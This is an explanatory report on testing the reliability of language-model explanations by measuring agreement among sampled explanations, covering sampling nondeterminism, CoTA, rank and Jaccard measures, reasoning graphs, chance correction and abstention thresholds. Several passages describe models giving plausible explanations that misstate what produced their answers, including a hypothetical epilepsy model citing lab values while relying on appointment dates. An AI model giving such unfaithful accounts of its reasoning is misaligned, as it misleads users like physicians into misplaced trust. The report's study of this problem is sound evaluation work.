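# Agreement among a language model's explanations as a test of their reliability

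## What is a model explanation, and what would make it reliable?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer questions and, when asked, give reasons for its answers. In this report, an *explanation* is any text in which a model gives reasons for its answer, whether it comes before or after the answer. It may be a paragraph, a list of steps or a few words marked as important. People use explanations to decide whether to trust an answer about a diagnosis, a contract or a sum. They often have little other evidence, because a model's inner workings consist of billions of numbers, which the companies behind the most capable models mostly keep private.

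A language model asked to explain the same thing twice may give different explanations. Researchers use this variation to test reliability. They sample many explanations, measure how much the explanations agree, and treat the level of agreement as a sign of how much to trust them. Whether the test works depends on what causes the differences and on what a reliable explanation should do.

### Why the same prompt gives different explanations

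A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. A complete output drawn this way is called a *sample*.

The *temperature* controls how far the draw can stray from the favourites. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

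$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model has only two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that chance to 88 per cent, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 62 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance approaches certainty, so by convention temperature 0 means always choosing the top-scoring token.

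Explanations are long, so random sampling has many chances to change them. If the most likely token has a 98 per cent chance of being chosen at each of 100 positions, a sample will follow the most likely path from beginning to end only about 13 per cent of the time. A departure also affects what follows, because the new token joins the text from which the model computes all later scores. One odd word near the start can therefore lead to a different order of steps or a different argument.

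A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should in theory prevent this. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He gave an open Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

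The cause is rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then takes 10²⁰ away returns 0, because the small number vanishes in the large one; if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. So the order of additions matters. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes that order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding can decide between them. With software that fixes the order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs came out the same. (Queens is part of New York City, so the texts that parted at that point had not yet disagreed about anything.)

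Some commercial models no longer let users change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error when a request sets the temperature to anything but its default, and temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, quotes a similar error message, in which 1 is the only permitted value. Experimenters can still sample such models repeatedly, but they can't vary the temperature to see how it affects agreement among the explanations.

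### Kinds of explanation

A single arithmetic question can illustrate every kind of explanation that matters here. Jake has 17 peaches, which is 11 fewer than Steven has. How many does Steven have? The answer is 28. The question comes from *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023), one of the first attempts to measure how much a model's explanations vary.

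A *chain of thought* is an explanation written as steps before the final answer. In the peaches example, the steps are that Jake has 11 fewer than Steven and that Jake has 17, so Steven has 17 + 11 = 28. The model computes its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can help produce it. But they may not, because the model might have answered 28 whatever the steps contained.

A model can also answer first and give its reasons afterwards, as in "28, because Steven has 11 more than Jake." These reasons cannot have influenced the answer, because the model had already written it. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) compared the two orders on four models. With the strongest, text-davinci-002, explaining first raised accuracy on a set of synthetic reading questions from 72.0 to 86.9 per cent, and explaining afterwards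 raised it to 81.1 per cent. The prompts contained worked examples with explanations, which evidently helped in either order. At most, the remaining difference of about six points comes from the model's own steps, and the results varied by several points with the choice of examples.

In current systems, it is harder to tell whether an explanation came before or after the answer. Many models now produce a long stretch of "thinking" before the reply that a user sees. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that this model's thinking is always on, that its text is empty by default, and that the service may decline requests to reproduce it in the reply. Users of recent Claude models can ask for a readable summary instead. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its open-weight model, states that one of the company's main programming interfaces does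 not offer the chain of thought of its hosted models "for the time being". A list of steps in a visible reply may therefore have been written after the model reached its answer in hidden thinking, which would make the list more like reasons given afterwards than like a chain of thought.

A *ranked list* gives only the words or factors that mattered most, without an argument. Tanneru and colleagues asked for an importance score for each word of the question, with the scores adding up to 100. In the reply they print, "peaches" gets 60, "Jake" 20 and "Steven" 20. The list is strange because it omits 17, 11 and the word "fewer", which are all needed to reach the answer, 28.

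Last, a *counterfactual edit* describes a change to the question and the answer that would follow. For the peaches, one would be "If Jake had 11 more than Steven instead of 11 fewer, the answer would be 6." In an example from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), a model classes a film review as negative and explains that replacing "boring" with "great" would have made it positive. Such an explanation is a prediction about the model, which anyone can check by making the edit and asking again.

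### What "reliable" can mean

People who call an explanation reliable may have any of four properties in mind, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

*Agreement* is how closely several explanations or answers match by some stated measure. It is a property of a set of outputs, not of a single explanation. *Correctness* is whether the answer is true. Suppose a model misreads "fewer" and subtracts, calculating that Steven has 17 − 11 = 6 peaches. If it makes that mistake in all of twenty samples, the explanations agree completely, but every answer is wrong.

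*Plausibility* is whether an explanation convinces a human reader. A convincing explanation can rest on a misreading. In one of Ye and Durrett's examples, OpenAI's InstructGPT was asked how many chapters an author's best-known manga series has. It identified the right series, wrote that it has 64 chapters, and answered 64, but the passage it was given listed 24 chapters for that series and 64 for a different title. Such errors were common on the synthetic questions. When InstructGPT gave its reasons after the answer, 95.2 per cent of its explanations supported the answer but only 51.6 per cent were true to the passage. (Ye and Durrett call supporting the answer "consistency", which is unrelated to agreement among samples.) A reader who checked only whether the reasons fit the answer would accept nearly all of these explanations.

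*Faithfulness* is whether the explanation states what led the model to its answer. It is by far the hardest of the four to check, because nobody has a record of the true reasons to compare the explanation with, and Agarwal and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a measure. Models produce plausible explanations more easily, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing and developers then train them further on the preferences of human raters, who reward text that sounds coherent. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this further training may even make explanations less faithful. They have not tested this experimentally, though it is easy to see how it could be true.

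A model's explanations can agree without being faithful. Suppose the peaches question appeared so often in a model's training data that the model memorized the answer, 28. The data also included thousands of worked problems of the same type, so when asked fifty times for the answer and then the reasons, the model writes each time that Steven has 11 more peaches than Jake and that 17 plus 11 makes 28. The explanations agree, and both the answer and the reasoning are correct, but the reasoning did not produce the answer. Changing 17 to 19 might reveal this if the model still answered 28. But the model could just as well do the new sum and answer 30, and then the test would not show how it got 28 in the original.

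An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Agarwal and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a student who asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorized the answer, 120, but 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 is a more useful explanation for the student. In their medical example, also hypothetical, such an explanation does harm. A model that predicts the risk of epilepsy cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, when its prediction really rests on the day of the week of the appointment or the number of days since the last one. A physician who would have rejected the real basis accepts the stated reasons. If the physician asked again several times as a precaution, the model might well give the same medical-sounding reasons, which would strengthen the physician's misplaced trust.

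### The scale that reads two kilograms too high

People who design tests and instruments have long had words for this. In measurement theory an instrument is *reliable* if it repeats itself and *valid* if it measures the right thing. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is perfectly reliable in this technical sense. Someone who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it five times, sees 72 five times, and has learned nothing about the fault. One can write each reading as

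$$x = t + b + e$$

where $t$ is the true weight, $b$ the constant error (here 2) and $e$ a random scatter that changes from one reading to the next. Comparing readings with one another gives information about $e$, and averaging many readings shrinks it. The constant error sits in every reading alike, so it drops out of every comparison between them. To find it, one needs something from outside, such as a weight whose mass one already knows.

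To test correctness, researchers can use questions with an answer key and count how often agreement goes with a right answer. They generally have no answer key for faithfulness, so they must rely on indirect tests. The model that has memorized 28 may also have a worse problem than a constant error. Like a scale with a stuck needle, which shows 72 whoever stands on it, the model may give the same response whatever it is asked to report on. Researchers can check for this by changing the case and seeing whether the response changes.

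Agreement among a scale's readings proves little, but if the readings for one person range from 66 to 74, most of them must be wrong. Disagreement among a model's explanations is less clearly a bad sign. As Da, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, different reasoning paths can lead to the same answer. One sample might add 11 to 17, and another might set up the equation $s - 11 = 17$ and solve it. Each explanation could be faithful to its own sample. A person on a scale has one weight, but every sample is a new run of the model, and the runs may not share a single reason for the answer.

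Researchers worried about the stability of explanations before language models wrote any. In the 2010s, they studied it in *feature attribution*, the family of methods that assign each word or pixel of an input a share of the responsibility for a model's output. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans et al., 2017) is one example. Many of these methods need access to a model's internals, which the owners of closed models don't give. Written explanations don't need this access, but they have the drawback of being outputs of the model themselves, whereas an attribution is a calculation that somebody performs on the model.

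### Judging an explanation from outside

One can judge an explanation without examining the model's internals in two ways: ask the model how confident it is in the explanation, or sample several outputs and compare them. Da and colleagues sort earlier work into the same two categories.

It is easy to ask a model how confident it is in its explanation. In the peaches example, Tanneru and colleagues had the model give a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent for each step and for the whole explanation, and it answered 100 per cent every time. It also gave 100 per cent to the ranked list that contained no number. Models tend to state nearly full confidence in whatever explanation they have produced.

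Comparing explanations takes more work, since each one needs several others to compare it with. Tanneru and colleagues obtained these in two ways. They sampled five explanations for the same question at a temperature of 1.0, so that any differences came from the random draw. They also worded the question in ten different ways, such as "How many peaches does Steven possess?", on the assumption that rewording leaves the right reasoning unchanged. If so, an explanation that changes with the wording depends on something it shouldn't. The assumption may not always hold, because InstructGPT wrote the paraphrases, and a paraphrase that alters the question counts unfairly against the explanation. With either method, someone must also decide whether adding 11 to 17 and solving $s - 11 = 17$ count as the same explanation before agreement can be measured.

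## How is agreement among explanations measured?

Measuring agreement takes four steps, whatever kind of explanation the model writes:

1. Choose what to vary, usually the wording of the question or the random draw.
2. Collect some number N of explanations under that variation.
3. Compare them with a *match function*, a rule that decides whether two outputs count as the same (or, in some versions, how nearly the same they are).
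4. Combine the comparisons into one score.

Each step leaves choices open, and these can move the score a good deal while the model's outputs stay exactly as they were. Take the last step. A model answers a question five times, and four of the outputs match while the fifth differs. The most common output has a share of 4/5, so self-consistency is 0.8. But one can also count matching pairs. Five outputs make ten pairs, of which six match, and that gives 0.6. In general, if $n$ outputs fall into groups of sizes $n_1, n_2, \ldots$, the share of matching pairs is

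$$\frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses this formula for models that turn written requirements into logical formulas, and also calls the result "self-consistency". Two papers could therefore report "self-consistency" scores of 0.8 and 0.6 for the same five outputs.

### Rewording the question, or asking it again

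Tanneru and colleagues ran two tests, one with ten paraphrases of a question and one with five samples of the same question at a temperature of 1. They call the paraphrase test *sample probing* and the resampling test *model probing*. (The names are unfortunate, since it is model probing that draws repeated samples.)

The paraphrases that Tanneru and colleagues print change the wording only slightly. For a problem about sisters collecting signatures, they print ten versions of one sentence, including "How many signatures must the sisters acquire to reach their goal?" An explanation that stays the same across all ten might still change if someone reordered the facts of the problem.

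If an experimenter samples the paraphrased prompts at a temperature above zero, explanations can disagree because of random sampling as well as wording. If a model's explanations match 70 per cent of the time when the prompt doesn't change, a score of 65 per cent across paraphrases is very little evidence about the effect of wording, because most of the disagreement would have occurred anyway. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by using deterministic decoding (as at temperature 0) and paraphrases that have passed a check. For models that no longer accept a temperature setting, the practical substitute is to measure agreement both across repeats of the same prompt and across paraphrases, then compare the two scores.

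Tanneru and colleagues compare each new explanation with the original one and average the results. Most later work compares every explanation with every other. The two methods can give very different scores. If five new explanations all match one another but none matches the original, the score against the original is 0, while 10 of the 15 pairs among the six explanations match, a score of 0.67. Comparing all pairs measures the model's behaviour on the question, which Da and colleagues state is their aim. A user deciding whether to believe a single explanation probably wants the comparison with the original, because it measures that particular explanation.

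### Ranked words

Ranked lists are the easiest explanations to compare. Suppose that a model, asked twice for the three most important words in the peaches question, gives "17, 11, fewer" and then "11, 17, fewer". *Overlap* is the share of words that the two top-$k$ lists have in common:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k} = \frac{3}{3} = 1$$

*Rank agreement* counts a word only if it also has the same position in both lists. Here only "fewer" does, so rank agreement is 1/3. Tanneru and colleagues define both measures and build their final score for word lists from rank agreement with $k = 3$.

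Overlap and rank agreement come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which studied feature attributions, not text written by a language model. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists about what makes two explanations disagree. Twenty-one named a different set of top features, which became the basis for overlap, and 18 named a different order among the top features, which became the basis for rank agreement. Sixteen also cared about the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary counts for more than credit score in a loan decision. The paper measures this with *pairwise rank agreement*, the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

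Pairwise rank agreement is often the fairer measure, because a shift in positions lowers rank agreement sharply. If the second list had been "fewer, 17, 11", every word would have moved and rank agreement would be 0, even though 17 still comes before 11. Pairwise rank agreement is 1/3 for this list and 2/3 for the list in which only 17 and 11 are swapped.

For lists of different lengths, *Jaccard similarity* divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two lists of three words that share two therefore score 2/4, instead of the 2/3 that overlap gives. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) applies Jaccard similarity to the medical concepts that six models cite, and reports an average of 0.088 between models whose answers agree 81 per cent of the time. Like overlap, Jaccard similarity does not take order into account. *MCIR* (2026), which ranks the inputs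 of predictive models by importance, therefore measures agreement separately for the top of the list and the complete ranking, because the top items can stay the same while the order below them changes.

It is also possible to compare the importance scores themselves. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, do this for small text classifiers, using *cosine similarity*:

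$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. It can be misleadingly high if all the numbers are positive. Suppose one explanation gives "peaches", "Jake" and "Steven" the scores 60, 20 and 20, and another gives them 40, 30 and 30. "Peaches" outweighs "Jake" three to one in the first list and only four to three in the second, yet the cosine similarity is 0.93. Sakib and colleagues take their scores from SHAP, a method that calculates each word's contribution to the output, and they acknowledge that any noise in SHAP's scores affects their measure. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 24 of whom thought that the raw values from different methods were not comparable. When a language model makes up its own scores, there is likewise no guarantee that 60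 means the same thing in two samples.

### Chains of thought

Two chains of thought can differ in length and phrasing and still make the same argument, so a comparison has to work by meaning. Tanneru and colleagues do this with an *entailment model*, which takes two sentences and judges whether one follows from the other. Their measure is CoTA, short for chain-of-thought agreement. Each step in chain $a$ counts if it matches at least one step in chain $b$, each step in $b$ counts if it matches at least one in $a$, and the total is divided by the number of steps in both:

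$$\text{CoTA}(a,b) = \frac{m_{ab} + m_{ba}}{N_a + N_b}$$

Here $m_{ab}$ is the number of steps in $a$ that have a match in $b$, $m_{ba}$ is the number in $b$ that have a match in $a$, and $N_a$ and $N_b$ are the total numbers of steps in $a$ and $b$. In the peaches example, suppose chain $a$ has three steps: Jake has 17 peaches; Steven has 11 more than Jake; Steven has 17 + 11 = 28. Chain $b$ has only the last two of these steps. Two steps in $a$ have a match in $b$, and both steps in $b$ have a match in $a$, so CoTA is (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

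Researchers who use the formula define a match differently. Tanneru and colleagues require that the two sentences entail each other. Da and colleagues, who compare CoTA with their own method, require entailment in only one direction, with a score of at least 0.7 from the entailment model. Suppose chain $b$ began with the vaguer "Steven has more peaches than Jake". The second step in $a$ entails this sentence but does not follow from it. CoTA drops to 0.4 if a match requires two-way entailment, and is 0.6 if one-way entailment is enough.

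CoTA ignores the order of the steps, so a chain agrees perfectly with a reversed copy of itself, even though the copy begins with the conclusion. This is useful for facts that can come in any order, but it loses important information when one step depends on another, because two chains can contain the same statements and connect them differently. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) is stricter and treats two chains as being at the same point only if everything written up to that point is similar. Two chains that state the same two facts in opposite order would be treated as different after the first step, although they could be treated as being at the same point after the second.

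A more serious weakness is that steps also match when they only repeat the question. In Tanneru and colleagues' peaches example, the first two of the three steps restate facts from the question, and only the last involves any reasoning. If another sample restated the same two facts but then subtracted, ending with 6 peaches instead of 28, four of the six steps across the two explanations would still match. CoTA would be 0.67 even though the two explanations reach different answers.

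The final score is the average CoTA between the new explanations and the original. Tanneru and colleagues call this average "uncertainty" (UNC), although it measures agreement, and a score of 1 means that all the explanations match. Elsewhere in the paper they call it "confidence", which is a much more accurate name. Comparing it with a true measure of uncertainty requires subtracting it from 1 first. Da and colleagues expect uncertainty to fall as faithfulness rises, but their formula for CoTA gives the agreement itself, with no subtraction. If they applied the formula as written, the signs of their CoTA results are reversed.

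### Embeddings and entailment scores

Another method compares whole explanations instead of matching their steps. It uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. As one of their baselines, Da and colleagues compute an embedding for each explanation and measure the straight-line distance between every pair. Others use cosine similarity.

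*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) measured agreement by having a DeepSeek model answer 44 questions about the same scientific paper in eight separate runs, then computing the cosine similarity between the answers for all 28 pairs of runs. The average was 0.664, and it varied little between pairs of runs (0.631 to 0.700) but a lot between kinds of question. Factual questions, such as the paper's publication reference, scored 0.921, while questions asking for a description of the data and sources scored 0.750. A similarity of 0.75 may therefore be normal for one question but worrying for another, so a single cut-off would mostly sort questions by type.

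Embeddings can also miss differences that matter to reasoning. "Steven has 11 more peaches than Jake" and "Steven has 11 fewer peaches than Jake" share a topic and nearly every word, so their embeddings can lie close together, though the answer to the problem depends on which one is correct.

An entailment model is better suited to detecting that. In another of Da and colleagues' baselines, the model scores each ordered pair of explanations from 0 to 1 for how far the first entails the second, and the distance is 1 minus the score. A long explanation may entail a short one that leaves out half the argument, while the short one doesn't entail the long one. Averaging the scores for the two directions hides this difference. A single score for two paragraphs also doesn't show which sentence lowered it.

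### Reasoning graphs

Da and colleagues try to keep both the meaning of an explanation's steps and the connections between them. They represent the explanation as a *graph*, a set of points (*nodes*) joined by arrows (*edges*). To build it, the model first lists the sub-questions it would need to answer, then answers each one. Finally, it follows worked examples to arrange the answers into a path from the original question to the conclusion. The answers become nodes and the sub-questions become edges.

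One of their examples is "If it is currently summer in Australia, what season is it in Canada?" One branch establishes that Australia is in the Southern Hemisphere, and another that Canada is in the Northern. The branches join at the observation that the hemispheres are opposite, which leads to opposite seasons. (The worked example in their prompt then concludes that it is summer in Canada, which can't have helped.)

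To compare two graphs, Da and colleagues ask how much editing would turn one into the other. This is the *graph edit distance*, and it has two kinds of cost:

- Replacing a node with a node from the other graph costs 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The same rule applies to edges.
- Deleting a node costs 1 minus its average similarity to the other nodes in its own graph. A node that repeats its neighbours is cheap to remove and a distinctive one is expensive.

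An algorithm finds the pairing of nodes and edges that gives the smallest total distance. For example, one graph might have three nodes and the other two. Two of the three nodes find partners at similarities of 0.95 and 0.90, which adds 0.05 + 0.10 to the distance. The third has no partner, and its average similarity to the rest of its graph is 0.70, so deleting it adds 0.30. The nodes therefore contribute 0.45, and the edges add to this. The full formula in the appendix counts unpaired parts only in the first graph. If the formula is applied as printed, swapping the two graphs would reduce the nodes' contribution to 0.15, although a distance should not depend on which graph comes first.

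This method compares explanations that the model assembled on request from sub-questions it answered separately, rather than explanations it wrote on its own. Some models are bad at assembling them. Of the five models tested, Phi4 and Llama3-8b produced usable graphs least often.

In *GRAPHEVAL*, Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026) build their graphs with a method closer to an ordinary chain of thought. The model writes three to six steps and marks each with the earlier steps it depends on. A second model then splits the steps into simple facts and carries the dependencies over. The splitting is the weak point, because the four models they tried for it got only 69 to 77 per cent of the dependencies right.

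They also correct for size. A long explanation has more nodes to edit than a short one, so its raw distances are larger even if the model is no less consistent. When they asked for longer chains, so that the graphs had about three times as many nodes, the raw distance rose to 3.4 times its original value. They therefore divide the distance by the average size of the two graphs, and then blend in the similarity of the conclusions:

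$$d = 1 - \left(0.4\,S_{\text{conc}} + 0.6\,e^{-5g^2}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the size-corrected graph distance and $S_{\text{conc}}$ is the cosine similarity of the two conclusions. The paper's example is a question about a laptop with 2 per cent battery and a charger within reach. Two of the five chains recommend plugging it in. Between these two, $g$ is 0.18 and $S_{\text{conc}}$ is 0.98, so the combined distance is about 0.10. The other three chains recommend lowering the screen brightness, and the combined distances involving them go up to 0.59.

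### Variance or mean?

Da and colleagues combine the distances into one score by taking their *variance*, the average squared deviation from their mean, and read a high variance as high uncertainty. This measure can give the same certainty to a model whose explanations all differ and one whose explanations are identical. If four explanations are each 0.8 away from every other, the six distances are equal, so their variance is zero. The variance is also zero for four copies of one explanation, because every distance is zero.

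Da and colleagues may not mean exactly this, because they define the variance over the complete table of distances, including each explanation's zero distance from itself. Those zeros partly fix the problem by giving the scattered set a variance of 0.12. But two pairs of identical explanations, with a distance of 0.8 between the pairs, have a variance of 0.16, so the scattered set still counts as more certain.

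| Four explanations | Mean distance | Variance of the six distances | Variance of the complete table |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three identical, one 0.8 away | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Two identical pairs, 0.8 apart | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All 0.8 apart | 0.80 | 0 | 0.12 |

The problem gets worse with more samples because the zeros make up a smaller share of the table. With ten explanations per question, as Da and colleagues used, a completely scattered set has a variance of 0.06, lower than the 0.16 for a set split into two groups of five.

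The mean distance puts the four cases in the order that most people would expect. Revalor and colleagues use it, and turn it into a coherence score of 1/(1 + mean distance). It has a blind spot of its own, because a mean of 0.53 can come from two camps or from four explanations that all differ moderately, and a user might well want to know which. Variance does carry some information about that. It would make a sensible second number to report alongside the mean, but it is a poor substitute for it. (None of this settles how well either score tracks faithfulness in experiments, where real distances are never as tidy as these.)

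Any average over pairs also rises slowly at first as repetition increases. Revalor and colleagues took sets of 20 varied chains and replaced a growing share of each set with near-copies of a single chain. The coherence score hardly moved until the copies made up about 40 per cent of the set, and then rose steeply towards 0.9. This is mostly because, when 40 per cent of the chains are copies, only about 16 per cent of the pairs consist of two copies. Revalor and colleagues point out that when copies fill the set, the score is the same whether the repeated chain is sound or a hallucination.

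### How many samples?

There is no standard number of explanations to compare. Da and colleagues looked for one in earlier work and found none. Tanneru and colleagues used five samples or ten paraphrases, and Revalor and colleagues used 20 samples at a temperature of 0.7.

To justify how many explanations they use, Tanneru and colleagues plot the average score against the number of explanations. The curve levels off as they add paraphrases and is roughly flat throughout for repeated samples. This is limited evidence that they use enough, because the expected value of an average is the same for five comparisons as for fifty. A curve averaged over many questions would be flat for repeated samples even if the score for each question were mostly noise. More samples make the score for a single question more precise. If a new explanation matches the original half the time, the score's standard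 error is 0.22 with five comparisons, 0.16 with ten and 0.11 with twenty. With five, it is hard to tell a question with a true agreement of 0.4 from one with 0.6.

Some scores are also biased when samples are few. If a model gives two explanations equally often, the true share of the most common one is 0.5, but in five samples one of them must come out ahead, so the expected share is 0.69. The share of matching pairs is unbiased and averages 0.5 at any sample size. *Semantic entropy*, a score that groups outputs by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups, tends to understate disagreement. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares estimates from 5 to 100 samples and finds that the usual calculation is too low at practical sample sizes. This happens because small samples often miss rare outputs. Five samples miss an explanation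 that the model gives 10 per cent of the time in 59 per cent of cases, and twenty samples miss it in 12 per cent.

The number of samples can be decided during sampling. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), the program keeps drawing samples until its estimate of semantic entropy is good enough, so it draws more only for the questions that need them.

### What the comparisons cost

When all explanations are compared in pairs, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of explanations. Five explanations form 10 pairs, ten form 45 and twenty form 190. CoTA compares each step in one chain with each step in the other, so for twenty chains of six steps, an entailment model must classify 6,840 pairs of steps, or twice that if it checks both directions. Comparing nineteen chains with one original requires only 684.

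Revalor and colleagues measured the computing time for sets of 20 chains, excluding the time to generate them. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, CoTA took 455 seconds per question, the method of Da and colleagues took 111, and Revalor and colleagues' own method took 1.35. CoTA was slower partly because Revalor and colleagues ran it on all pairs, whereas the original formula needs only comparisons with one explanation. Da and colleagues' method was slower partly because its program recomputes embeddings for every pair, while Revalor and colleagues' program computes each embedding once and reuses it. Graph edit distance has no known fast exact solution, so both groups use a faster approximate matching.

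### Agreement by chance

A score of 0.5 should be compared with the score expected by chance, which is simple to calculate for word lists. The peaches question contains 13 different words, so two lists of three words drawn at random from it would have an expected overlap of 3/13, or 0.23, and an expected rank agreement of 1/13, or 0.08. But a model is unlikely to list "than" or "if". If it chooses only among the six words "Jake", "Steven", "peaches", "fewer", 11 and 17, the overlap expected by chance rises to 0.5.

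Statisticians met this problem in *feature selection*, where a program picks the most useful variables from a large set, and researchers check whether it picks the same ones each time. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) lists a correction by Kuncheva for two sets of $c$ items out of $m$ possible ones, of which they share $r$:

$$\frac{rm - c^2}{c(m-c)}$$

Overlap corrected for chance is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. For example, two lists that share two of their three words have an uncorrected overlap of 0.67. The corrected score is 0.57 if the model chose from 13 words and 0.33 if it chose from six. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists such a correction among the properties that a stability measure should have. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar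 Features* (2020) compares measures on all 16,384 ways of choosing two sets from seven features, and the only measure without the correction behaves very differently from the others. The overlap and rank measures that Tanneru and colleagues use have no correction for chance.

For explanations in sentences, no formula gives the chance level, but one can measure it by comparing explanations of unrelated questions. Revalor and colleagues did something close to this when they replaced the chains for one question with chains for other questions. Coherence fell from between 0.42 and 0.69, depending on the dataset, to between 0.34 and 0.41. The 0.42 belongs to the AIME problems, so on the hardest questions the model's real explanations scored at most 0.08 higher than a collection of explanations about different things. (The formulas that Revalor and colleagues print can't produce a score below about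 0.42, so they must have plotted a slightly different quantity.)

Chance also affects comparisons between different kinds of agreement. The medical models in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* agree far more on answers than on the concepts they cite. But models usually have far fewer possible answers to choose from than possible reasons, so some of that gap would exist even if they were guessing.

### When the match function is wrong

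A match function can mistakenly treat outputs that mean the same thing as different, which inflates disagreement, or treat outputs that mean different things as the same, which hides it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes both mistakes as sources of error in its own results.

Entailment models group short answers with a tolerable error rate. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that one model's groupings were 94 per cent accurate, based on checks by Claude 4.5 that researchers then reviewed by hand. Most of the errors separated answers that meant the same thing, typically long-winded ways of saying "I don't know". Accuracy is probably lower for explanations, which are longer and leave more room for error.

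Entailment models can also fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tests one on labelling scientific claims as supported, contradicted or undecided by the evidence. On one dataset it was 74 per cent accurate, about as good as much larger language models. On a set of clinical claims its accuracy was 27 per cent, and it labelled 697 of 1,587 claims "Contradict" when none of them had that label. Much of the problem was the rule for turning the model's output into a label. The model usually gave most of its probability to "neutral", but the rule compared only the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. Of the 978 undecided claims that were wrongly labelled, 61.5 per cent had over 90 per cent of the probability on "neutral". A fixed cut-off like the 0.7 of Da and colleagues would have avoided this error, since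 neither of the other labels can reach 0.7 when "neutral" has 90 per cent.

Sensitivity to wording is more worrying here, because a match function is supposed to ignore differences in wording. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes tests with pairs of sentences that an entailment model had itself classified as equivalent. Replacing one with the other could still change how the model classified its relation to a third sentence. Explanation A may therefore match B, and B may match C, while A doesn't match C, in which case the number of groups depends on the order in which the program compares them. Large language models are generally better judges, but they also make mistakes. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), one model was given 180 pairs of identical statements and answered in one case that the statement did not follow from itself.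 Its stated reason was that both "convey the same information".

In CoTA, false matches make long explanations seem to agree more than short ones, even when they have nothing in common. Each step needs only one match, and a longer chain offers more chances for a false one. If the entailment model wrongly matches 2 per cent of unrelated steps, and these errors are independent, a step with ten candidates has an 18 per cent chance of finding a false partner. With forty candidates the chance is 55 per cent. An experimenter can estimate the effect by running the match function on equally long explanations of unrelated questions, or choose the cut-off using pairs that people have already judged. Making the model pick its reasons from a fixed list would make matching trivial, but a short list raises the agreement expected by chance.

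## How does agreement become a confidence score or a decision to abstain?

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and eight of the answers match. With that much agreement, the model might be right 95 per cent of the time on easy questions but only half the time on hard ones. Someone has to set a *threshold*, the level of agreement below which the system *abstains*, saying "I don't know" instead of answering. To choose a threshold well, they have to test it on questions with known answers and count the wrong answers the system still gives.

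Many studies set no threshold for abstaining because they check only whether a score tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a score can rank errors well without certifying the error rate among the answers that a system actually gives.

Semantic entropy, one of the best-known scores, illustrates the gap. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, give the formula as

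$$SE = -\sum_C p(C)\log p(C)$$

where each $C$ is a group of samples with the same meaning. In the simplest version, $p(C)$ is the share of samples in the group. If eight of ten samples answer 28 and two answer 6, the entropy is 0.50. If the two odd samples differ from each other as well, it rises to 0.64, although self-consistency is 0.8 in both cases.

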